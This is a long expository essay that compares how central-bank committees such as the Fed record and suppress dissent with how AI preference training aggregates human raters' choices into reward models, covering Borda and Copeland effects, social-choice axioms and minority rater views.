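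The main argument for this arrangement is that the members are supposed to set policy for the whole euro area. If the bank published individual votes, newspapers and politicians in each country could judge their governor by whether the vote suited that country. A governor from a country in recession might then feel obliged to vote for a cut that the euro area didn't need. Otmar Issing, then the bank's chief economist, defended collective accountability along these lines in a 1999 exchange with the economist Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's committee. Buiter thought such an independent central bank owed the public a record of who had voted for what.

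A second justification for collective responsibility applies to any country. Interest rates affect the economy partly through people's expectations, so a committee may want households and investors to hear one explanation of its decision. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, has warned that a central bank with too many competing voices may fail to communicate a clear message.

Issing's argument seems stronger for the euro area than for the United Kingdom, where committee members don't represent regions. But it doesn't remove the problem Buiter identified. When a collective decision goes wrong, all members share the blame equally, even those who argued against it, and the public can't tell whose judgment to trust next time. Members may also have less reason to prepare a careful case if nobody outside the room will connect it with them.

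The need for a clear message is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a committee can publish individual views and still explain its decision collectively. Bailey tried to do this at the November 2025 press conference, when he told reporters that he and his colleagues were there to discuss the committee's decision, not their own paragraphs, which anyone could read in the minutes.

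## Why published votes understate disagreement

A committee member who disagrees with a decision can still vote for it. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, told the Federal Open Market Committee that inflation risks called for tighter policy, then voted to leave interest rates unchanged. Anyone reading only the votes would count her as a supporter of the decision.

Minehan's doubts are public only because the Fed releases word-for-word transcripts of its meetings after five years. Economists have compared such records with the votes to estimate how much disagreement the votes don't show.

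### What members wanted and how they voted

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of 268 Fed meetings from 1966 to 1990. About 18 people took part in a typical meeting, including Reserve Bank presidents who could speak but not vote that year. The data contain 4,772 observations, one for each person at each meeting.

At least two research assistants read each record, a third dealt with discrepancies, and Howes and colleagues made the final classifications. Before each meeting, Fed staff circulated a document that usually set out three policy options, labelled A, B and C, and members often just named a letter. The economists converted the letter into the interest rate it implied, or used a figure in between if a member asked for a compromise. They could work out a preferred rate in 3,008 cases.

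On average, about 18% of participants wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the one the committee chose, and about 10% wanted one at least half a point away. The shares were very similar among those with a vote, but only 8% of votes were dissents. Even if every dissenter wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away, more than half of the voters with that preference still voted for the decision. These figures are based on each person's final stated preference, so they leave out disagreements that members settled during the meeting.

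Members had the same staff forecasts but differed more in how they thought the economy worked. In 1968 the president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank cited research suggesting that slower money growth would cut inflation from 4% to 2.5% and reduce economic growth by only half a point. In 1970 the president of the Minneapolis bank argued that faster money growth would raise output a lot and prices only a little. People with such different beliefs can vote the same way one month and differently the next, and readers can't tell why from the votes alone.

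Howes and colleagues argue that participants spoke candidly because they had no reason to expect publication. Their argument is more convincing for later meetings. Until 1976 the records were third-person summaries that the Fed released after about five years, so earlier speakers had some reason to be careful.

### How closely decisions followed the chair

Howes and colleagues also compared the rate change each person wanted with the change the committee made, a relationship they call passthrough. A member's passthrough is 1 if the committee's rise was on average one point larger when that member wanted a rise one point larger, and 0 if the member's wishes had no relationship with the outcome.

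The chair's passthrough was 0.82, with a standard error of 0.20. It was about 0.42 for a group made up of the other governors and the New York president, 0.39 for other presidents with a vote and 0.34 for presidents without one. The difference between these other presidents with a vote and those without one was not statistically significant, so having a vote seems to have mattered little.

A high passthrough does not prove that a chair has power, because a chair who sounds out colleagues and then proposes whatever most of them will accept would also have one. When the researchers averaged the preferences within each group, passthrough rose to about 0.55 for both governors and voting presidents, which was still below the chair's but closer to it than the individual figures were.

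The size of a disagreement had little effect on whether a member dissented. A member whose preferred rate was a percentage point from the committee's average was only about six percentage points more likely to vote against the decision. Who chaired the committee mattered at least as much. After accounting for the size of disagreements, members were about 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, and about five points more likely under Paul Volcker or Alan Greenspan. A rise in dissents may therefore reflect a more tolerant or weaker chair rather than more disagreement.

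Howes and colleagues expected more dissents near the end of a chair's term, when the chair has less power to discourage them. The four dissents in April 2026 fit this, since that was the last meeting before Kevin Warsh took over. But dissents continued under Warsh, who had asked for a "good family fight". Burns (2026) reports in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* that no new chair had faced so many dissents so soon in over half a century. The economic outlook was also changing, so these few meetings can't separate the effect of leadership from that of harder decisions.

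### The price of a dissent

Why do members who disagree so rarely vote that way? Howes and colleagues suggest that dissenting costs them influence. Let $d$ be the rate change a member wanted, $D$ the number of times that member dissented at the previous four meetings, and $\Delta r$ the change the committee made. The researchers estimated

$$\Delta r = \alpha + \beta d + \gamma D + \delta (d \times D) + \varepsilon$$

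Here $\beta$ is the passthrough for someone with no recent dissents, and $\delta$ is how much it changes with each dissent. The estimates were 0.421 and −0.082, so passthrough was 0.339 for someone with one recent dissent, almost a fifth lower than for someone with none. For comparison, each favourable mention by a colleague, net of unfavourable ones, raised a voting member's passthrough by about 0.02.

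The researchers also tried a simpler measure, whether a member had dissented at all in the previous four meetings. The full controls in the table account for fixed differences between members, their recent preferences, and how far those preferences were from their colleagues'.

| Measure of dissent | Controls | Passthrough without dissent | Change after dissent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
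| Each dissent | None | 0.421 | −0.082 | 0.038 |
| Each dissent | Full | 0.407 | −0.058 | 0.033 |
| Any dissent | None | 0.424 | −0.144 | 0.075 |
| Any dissent | Full | 0.410 | −0.112 | 0.069 |

All four estimates are negative, but only the first is significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.156 to −0.008. The last is not significant even at the 10% level. The data suggest a penalty, but its size is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

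Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that other members were punishing dissenters. Howes and colleagues point out that members may dissent once they realise they have lost the argument for the foreseeable future. Suppose the committee is starting a long series of rate cuts, and a member who wants higher rates votes against the first. Later decisions will keep going against that member, even if the others listen as carefully as before. The controls for recent disagreement only partly address this, because they can't capture what a member expects to happen next.

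The researchers nevertheless favour the punishment explanation in their conclusion, and they describe dissent as harmful to dissenters in *How the Fed makes decisions*, a column for general readers. The evidence seems to show only that dissenting did not help members get their way over the next four meetings. Members who believe they will be punished for dissenting may also keep quiet, whether or not they would be.

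### Measuring disagreement from what members said

Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, looked for "hidden dissent" in transcripts from 370 meetings between 1976 and 2018. They trained a language-processing model in four steps:

1. They collected what each voting member said at a meeting and removed sentences with no economic content.
2. They converted each remaining sentence into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
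3. The model compared the member's sentences with the chair's and learned to predict whether the member would vote no.
4. They used the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, as the member's hidden dissent score.

The average score was 0.32, although only 6.9% of the votes were dissents. Because dissents are rare, Tsang and Yang trained the model on equal numbers of yes and no votes, which pushes scores up. If the model were otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.32 would correspond to only about a 3% chance of a no vote at the true rate of dissent, so the average doesn't mean that a third of members secretly objected.

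The model predicted 84% of votes correctly in transcripts it had not seen, but always predicting yes would be right about 93% of the time in a typical sample.

The better evidence for the score is that it rises with things that ought to cause disagreement. It rose when inflation was rising, whereas the share of dissenting votes had no reliable link to inflation or unemployment once Tsang and Yang allowed for members' backgrounds. It was higher when members' own projections for interest rates were further apart, though across 29 meetings this explained only about an eighth of its variation. It was also higher when the Fed's rate was further from the rate that a separate economic calculation found best.

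These checks suggest that the scores contain information about disagreement that the votes miss. The scores don't show how many members disagreed, or whether they wanted higher or lower rates. The model learned from members who voted no, so it can find only members who talk like dissenters and will miss anyone who disagrees but says nothing.

### The December 2025 projections

The Fed sometimes publishes evidence of hidden disagreement much sooner. On 10 December 2025 its committee voted 9–3 to cut the rate by a quarter of a point. According to the minutes, two of the dissenters wanted no cut and the third wanted a cut twice as large (Federal Reserve, 2025).

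All the participants, with or without a vote, had also submitted the interest rate they thought appropriate for the end of the year. They could update these projections until just before the vote, and there were no more meetings in 2025, so each figure was in effect a view on whether to cut that day. Six participants favoured no cut, according to S&P Global (2025). A reporter quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025) describes the four of them who had not formally dissented as "soft dissents".

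These figures don't show that four members voted against their own judgment, because the projections are anonymous and seven of the 19 participants had no vote. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* cautioned that some of the six may have been non-voters. If all four were non-voters, every voter who opposed the cut voted against it, and the vote understated disagreement only because it left some participants out. Bloomberg Law's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reports that a large group of non-voting presidents had signalled opposition, which supports this explanation for at least part of the gap.

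The minutes also record milder doubt among supporters of the cut, a few of whom called the decision finely balanced or said they could have supported no change. The vote count doesn't show this doubt, because a yes from someone who is 51% convinced is recorded the same way as a yes from someone who is certain.

### What changed when transcripts became public

Before 1993, most members of the Fed's committee did not know that the staff were keeping transcripts. The Fed disclosed them that year under pressure from Congress, and agreed to publish them after a delay. Howes and colleagues stopped their study at 1990 because earlier research by Ellen Meade had found that publication made dissent and controversial views less common.

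If people will later read their remarks, members have reason to prepare more carefully, but also to avoid saying anything that might look foolish. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to separate these effects in a 2018 study of the transcripts from Greenspan's time as chair. They compared newer members with more experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more to gain or lose from how they appear.

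Hansen and his co-authors found evidence of both effects. After 1993, newer members brought more data and covered more subjects when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. They also took less part in the back-and-forth over policy, which suggests conformity. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured whether other members later took up the subjects a speaker had raised. By this measure newer members became more influential, so the researchers concluded that the benefits of preparation outweighed the effects of conformity.

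That conclusion concerns the quality of discussion, which can improve even as members reveal less about where they disagree. In 2008 Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan after the change. This also makes Tsang and Yang's measure harder to interpret, because a drop in hidden dissent after 1993 could mean that members agreed more or that they had become more guarded.

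### The case against disagreeing in public

Central bankers have reasons unrelated to their careers to keep disagreements quiet. The Chicago Fed's *Communicating Monetary Policy by Committee* (2025) describes a study of 481 speeches by Fed officials since 2007. The researchers measured how much each speech surprised investors by tracking interest-rate futures from 10 minutes before it began until 20 minutes after it ended. They then measured how similar each speech's text was to the chair's most recent press conference.

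When a speech similar to the chair's remarks made investors expect higher rates, short-term interest rates rose and expected inflation and share prices fell, as they would after an ordinary rate rise. When a speech unlike the chair's had the same initial effect on futures, interest rates rose less, and expected inflation and share prices went up. The economists conclude that conflicting remarks create noise and make it harder for the Fed to control inflation expectations.

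The study measured speeches rather than votes, and a speech can differ from the chair's press conference because it covers another subject or responds to newer data. The economists suggest that investors may treat such a speech as news about the economy. If an official unexpectedly calls for higher rates, investors may infer that growth and inflation are stronger than they had thought. That would be useful information, even though it weakens the effect the chair intended.

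Keeping disagreement out of the votes may only delay investors' reaction to it. Tsang and Yang used a second model to estimate hidden dissent from the Fed's minutes. When newly published minutes revealed more of it, share prices fell, and expected volatility and long-term interest rates rose.

Policy is also less predictable when a committee is closely divided, because one member's change of mind can reverse a decision. Suppose each of nine members has an independent 10% chance of switching sides before the next meeting. A 5–4 majority would then become a minority 29% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for an 8–1 majority. Keeping the votes secret would leave policy just as likely to change and give the public less warning.

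Jerome Powell, then the chair, said in December 2025 that he did not think the Fed was near the point where dissents become counterproductive. He said that inflation and unemployment called for opposite policies and that one could make a case for either side. Howes and colleagues similarly argue that disagreement naturally results from uncertainty about the economy. These arguments justify disagreement within the committee better than they justify every member giving speeches about it.

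### What a voting record needs

A voting record can measure disagreement only if it includes the reasons for the votes. Of the 503 dissents at the Fed between 1936 and September 2025, 62 were for neither tighter nor easier policy, according to data that Tsang and Yang cite. Even a dissent with a clear direction can mislead. Jerry Jordan, a Reserve Bank president, dissented for easier policy in 1992 and for a larger rate rise in 1994. Jordan's objection both times was that the Fed was not doing enough to make its policy credible, but from the votes alone Jordan seems to have changed sides.

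Members also need to be able to dissent without losing influence. Hiding names from the public, as Australia's central bank does, protects members from outside pressure but not from a chair who knows how everyone voted. The British practice of publishing a signed paragraph from every member may help more, because dissenters are then not the only ones who have to explain themselves. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing imposes a much harsher penalty than any that Howes and colleagues found.

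Finally, a record should include what members thought before they heard one another. Final votes, like a unanimous jury verdict, don't show who gave way. If members wrote down a preferred rate and their reasons before the meeting, readers could see who had changed position and judge whether a good argument had persuaded them. The Fed's December projections came close to this, but they had no names attached, so nobody outside could match them to votes.

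Publishing initial views under members' names would make members more accountable, but the experience after 1993 suggests that they become more guarded even when publication is five years away. A reasonable compromise would be to publish votes and reasons immediately and initial views later, although some members would still hold back.

Raters of AI outputs usually judge alone, so developers already collect the independent first opinions that a committee's votes leave out.

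## How preference training combines raters' choices

Many developers ask only one person to choose between each pair of replies. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the convention. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same, partly because a second rater would double the cost. Some researchers discard extra judgments to imitate this practice. The dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025) had four judgments per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers, but the researchers trained on only one of the four, picked at random.

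### What happens to several judgments

Developers who collect several judgments often take the majority's choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a project with 16 raters, at least three of whom judged each pair of AI-written research reports. Raters could not record a tie. Before starting, they had to agree with at least 80% of a set of reference answers, which may have excluded some people who would have dissented. They also had to write down the main reason for each choice, much as the Bank of England's committee members explain their votes, but the project used those reasons only for auditing and quality control, not for training.

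Another option is to remove items on which raters split. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a pipeline with three raters per pair that discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. With a forced choice, three raters can only agree at 67% or 100%, so the pipeline keeps only unanimous pairs. This is like requiring a unanimous jury and discarding every case in which the jury is hung.

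Developers can also ask raters to score each reply, then average the scores. Lambert reports that most developers keep these scores but don't train on them.

It is hard to say how common each practice is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that many prominent projects take a majority vote before training, which is hard to reconcile with the single-rater convention. Published reports don't always show which practice was used. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper disclosed that each rater ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons, but Xiao and colleagues still had to argue, on the basis of cost, that only one rater had judged each comparison. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of human preference data published with an account of how the company collected it. Contracts with data vendors often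 restrict such releases. For closed models, outsiders cannot check whether the finished model reflects the instructions given to raters.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scored reply has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model fits the data worse. For each record the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one.

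Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. The average loss is then lowest when the formula also gives 60%, so the fitted gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

A 51% majority would give a gap of 0.04 and a 90% majority a gap of 2.2. The gap preserves how divided the raters were, even though the model gets no information about who they were. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap is best. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so something else, such as a penalty on large scores, has to limit the gap.

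Training data can preserve the 60% split even if each comparison has a single rater. A reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and if different raters judge them, about 60% of the labels will favour the A-like reply. Picking one of four judgments at random, as in *ResponseRank*, also preserves the split on average.

Merging the raters' judgments before fitting exaggerates the majority's preference. If three raters drawn from this population judge each pair, their majority favours A 64.8% of the time, and the fitted gap rises to 0.610. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, all three raters choose A for 21.6% of pairs and B for 6.4%, and the developer discards the other 72%. The gap is then ln(21.6/6.4), or 1.216, exactly three times the original.

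### From scores to behaviour

The developer next adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Pushing too hard can produce text very unlike anything the original model would write, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from that model. The penalty is a weight $b$ times a standard measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the well-known solution, in which the original model's odds between two replies change by a factor that depends on the score gap:

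$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{b}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model's odds of giving A are exp(0.405/$b$). At $b$ = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so A appears 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. At $b$ = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time. The table shows how the penalty combines with the choice of labels when 60% of raters prefer A.

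| Labels used for training | Score gap | A's share at b = 1 | A's share at b = 0.5 | A's share at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater per comparison | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| Majority of three raters | 0.610 | 65% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Unanimous threes only | 1.216 | 77% | 92% | over 99.99% |

The preference of a 40% minority of raters can therefore be reflected in the reward model but almost absent from the responses users see. Someone who inspected only the reward model would find the disagreement properly recorded. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the scores.

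The formula describes the ideal end point, which real training may not reach. That end point also depends on the original model. If the original model gave B three times as often as A, the trained model would give A only a third of the time, even at $b$ = 1. Still, the calculation shows that $b$, which looks like a technical setting, can affect a minority more than the labelling rule does.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. Xiao and colleagues argue that always giving A ignores everyone who prefers B, and that it would be fairer for the model to give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. That holds for some questions of taste. But if the model picks at random in those proportions, regardless of who is asking, users get the reply they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always gives A. Matching the split makes even less sense if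 B is factually wrong.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

With more than two replies, a single set of scores has to reconcile many comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices affected by hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a rater's choice but that the reward model does not see, such as who the rater was or what they were trying to judge. They found that when training pools such choices, the fitted scores rank replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

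With unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score, the best fit makes each reply's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. Otherwise, adjusting the reply's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as their actual average win rates.

Take five raters and three replies. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

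| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats each of the others by three votes to two and is the first choice of most raters. The reward model still scores B highest. Its scores imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% would. With equal starting odds and $b$ = 0.1, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time.

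Whether that result is bad depends on what you want from the rule. B is everyone's first or second choice, while two raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that a Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable replies over divisive ones, and that critics say it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win the pooled vote, although long and short ones would each satisfy users more on average.

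It is harder to defend B winning only because C is included. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have won with 60%. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one reply's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. A committee setting interest rates would not accept a vote in which the choice between 3.75% and 4% depended on how often staff had mentioned 5%. Collecting more data does not help, because the result depends on which replies were compared. Those replies usually come from a language model, which may write the same answer many times in slightly different words, and Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies can also shift the scores.

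### Raters with different aims

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The labels used to train the reward model don't include which criterion the rater used.

The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time and the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%. The pooled model, a compromise that no rater had chosen, did so 25.1% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model picked the more helpful reply 68.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6% and far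 above the harmlessness model's 49.5%, which was no better than chance.

Comparisons, like majority votes, don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. If everyone reliably picks the reply they prefer, the recorded choices are the same whether reading about the grants helps low-income students a little or a great deal, so training on those choices gives the same result in both cases.

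Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons. Ratings would in principle avoid this problem, because a model fitted to them in the usual way learns the average rating. Doing better with comparisons requires some information about the raters, and even knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person helps. A developer who removes rater identities to simplify the data loses that information.

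A Borda count can also reward dishonest answers. In the example with five raters, the three who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. The three would need to know roughly how the others were choosing, and raters working alone seldom know this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed remedy called Median-of-MLEs, which takes a median of fitted models. This makes exaggeration less useful, much as majority voting does on a rate-setting committee.

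### When the model contradicts every rater

Social choice theorists assess voting rules by axioms, properties that a reasonable rule should have. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The second axiom doesn't always apply, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking can match.

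The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the example of the five raters, the majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, but the scores give B, A, C. Pooled training would therefore at least respect unanimous choices if the model could give every reply whatever score fitted best. But real reward models have to score replies that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text.

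Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry loss, along with a wide class of similar losses, can then violate both axioms. A simplified version of their example has two features, detail and warmth:

- Reply A has 2 points of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 and 1, and C has none of either.
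- Three raters in five like detail and like warmth twice as much, so they rank the replies A, B, C. The other two care only about avoiding detail and rank them C, B, A.
- The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero. Scores then rise in equal steps from C to B to A, which is what these votes call for.
- Now add D, which is almost identical to C but has a thousandth of a point less detail and a thousandth more warmth. All five raters prefer D to C. Adding D nearly duplicates C's comparisons with A and B, which moves the best weights to about 0.20 for detail and 0.10 for warmth. Detail still counts for more, so the model scores C higher.

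Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the training loss, so disagreement puts an overall limit on the size of the weights. Within that limit, common comparisons and those between very different replies influence the weights most, while a unanimous preference between two near-identical replies has very little influence.

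In this example, C scores only about 0.0001 above D, a violation that would barely affect behaviour even at $b$ = 0.1. The theorem shows that the standard method isn't guaranteed to respect a unanimous preference, but it doesn't establish how often the method overrides one that matters. Complete agreement also becomes rarer as the number of raters grows. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are a large group of raters.

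Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can still violate unanimity, including when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network of any fixed width with limits on its weights. They conjecture that the same is true of the far larger networks behind language models. A weighted-sum model always respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between replies evenly and all differences have the same length. No real dataset meets these conditions, but developers could get closer to them by rescaling or reweighting comparisons.

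### What majority labels restore

A developer can replace the raters' choices on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the scores. Xiao and colleagues show that training then follows the Copeland rule if the model can give every reply any score. This rule ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the five-rater example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also has a practical advantage over pooling, because a reply that beats all others stays on top whichever of those others the developer leaves out.

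Ge and colleagues find that, with a weighted-sum model, using majority labels restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which requires the model to respect every unanimous preference. No such rule that uses only majority labels can guarantee both. When the features make it impossible to match every majority at once, the model must go against some of them. The labels don't show which majorities were unanimous, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Ge and colleagues propose a modified Copeland rule that cannot overturn a unanimous preference. To apply it, the developer needs a record of which votes were unanimous.

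Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary training works well despite failing so many axioms. If each comparison has one rater, every label is all or nothing, and the fitted scores satisfy pairwise majority consistency. The proof is correct, but the "majority" for each comparison is just the one rater who labeled it. If 60% of people prefer A, a single randomly chosen rater will pick B 40% of the time, and the theorem then guarantees scores that favor B, so it doesn't show that the model follows what most people want.

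These results give a minority no reason to welcome majority labels. In the five-rater example, the majority ranking A, B, C contradicts each of the two outvoted raters on two of their three comparisons and never contradicts the other three raters. The pooled ranking B, A, C contradicts every rater exactly once. Majority labels restore consistency by discarding the information that made this compromise possible, which is that all five raters prefer B to C but disagree about where A ranks.

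The contrast is sharper when the same raters always lose. Suppose 51% of raters take one side on every comparison and 49% take the other. Pooled training gives a score gap of 0.04 between two replies, so even at $b$ = 0.1 the model gives the majority's reply only 60% of the time. If the developer instead labels each pair by the majority of the whole group, every label favours the 51%, and the gap is the same as if all the raters had agreed. Like Louisiana's outvoted jurors, the 49% then have no effect on the result, and the training data doesn't even include a count of their votes.

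Hollender and Kraiczy have a related doubt about majority consistency. If raters fall into two camps, the axiom requires the model to switch completely from one camp's view to the other's when the second camp grows from 49% to 51% of raters. They suggest that a position between the two would be better in many applications. The objection is weaker for questions of fact, since a compromise between a correct answer and a wrong one has little appeal.

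### Voting rules as training losses

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-training objective amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. An, Nakshbandi and Du try to make the choice deliberate by writing loss functions that correspond to known voting rules.

One of their targets is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Counting contradictions directly doesn't suit ordinary training, which needs a loss that changes smoothly as the scores change. Their "Soft Kemeny" loss for each choice is

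$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d/\tau}}$$

where $d$ is again the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. As the setting $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss approaches 1 when the model contradicts the rater and 0 when it agrees. The Bradley–Terry loss, by comparison, keeps growing as the model becomes more confident of the opposite view. It is about 5 when $d$ is −5, so strongly contradicting a few raters is expensive, and that favours compromises like B. Under the Kemeny rule a contradiction costs the same however large the gap. The ranking A, B, C contradicts four of the five raters' fifteen choices and B, A, C contradicts five, so A wins.

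The second loss, "Soft Copeland", levels off similarly and adds a penalty on large gaps. Its connection to the Copeland rule seems looser than the name suggests. In the sharpest limit, and without the penalty, it subtracts one for each choice the model's ranking matches and adds one for each it contradicts. Minimising that total is the same as minimising contradictions, which is the Kemeny rule again.

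An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial votes over five, seven or nine options. When the votes came from a mixture of groups with different preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to give first place to an option that beat each of the others. Soft Kemeny never failed, and Soft Copeland succeeded whenever that option's lead was stable. The tests used a freely adjustable score for each option and no language model, so they don't show how the losses would behave in a real reward model. In their table of properties, An and colleagues also list the weighted-sum version of the Kemeny rule as respecting unanimous preferences, but Ge and colleagues had found that it can violate them.

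Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, start from the axioms instead. They allow a small correction to each reply's weighted-sum score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, their method drops some of them and keeps all the unanimous ones. The corrections exist only for replies in the data and can't be used to score new ones, so a second version of the method also reduces the violations that remain without them. On a dataset that records each rater's choices, this version produced 16.12% fewer violations than a weighted-sum model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a modest gain. That figure counts violations of unanimous and majority preferences together.

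Soft Kemeny and Soft Copeland both aim to follow majorities more faithfully, so they don't help a group that is always outvoted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists two separate failures, diluting what a majority wants and smoothing away rare but important preferences. An advantage of both methods over majority labels is that they use individual choices. A developer who has kept those choices can train under several rules and compare the results.

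## Which rater judgments are lost when labels are merged

If two raters call a post hateful and a third calls it offensive but not hateful, a majority label drops the third answer. That answer may have been a wrong click, a different reading of the instructions, or the view of the only rater who understood the insult. Researchers need the separate labels to find out which. Several studies from 2026 used separate labels to examine outvoted judgments.

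### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, 950 posts had split labels. On 405 of these (42.6%), the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. These splits are all 2–1, so a majority label drops one rater's judgment on each post.

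If raters had picked among the three labels at random, about 25% of splits would have been of this kind, so disagreement does cluster at this boundary. The reason is less clear. "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so raters can depart from it in either direction, and posts with that majority label therefore split most often, 67.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. Muhumuza and colleagues report a significance test alongside the 42.6% figure, but it compares these three rates.

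HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that led them to their label, which gives some evidence about whether their disagreements came from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of raters who disagreed at this boundary and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.586, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who agreed on the label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

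Many of the outvoted raters therefore seem to have read the post properly but placed the boundary between labels differently. The highlights can't show whether they had different values or just understood the word "hate" differently, and HateXplain has no information about raters' backgrounds. A classifier trained on the majority labels reflected little of this disagreement. Its confidence averaged 71% on the posts it mislabeled at this boundary.

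### Replies that most raters accepted

Choosing a single winner can also hide replies that a majority supports. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 107 prompts about life in Malaysia, each with three replies written by different language models. Three participants judged each reply acceptable or unacceptable and briefly explained why, and they could accept as many replies as they liked.

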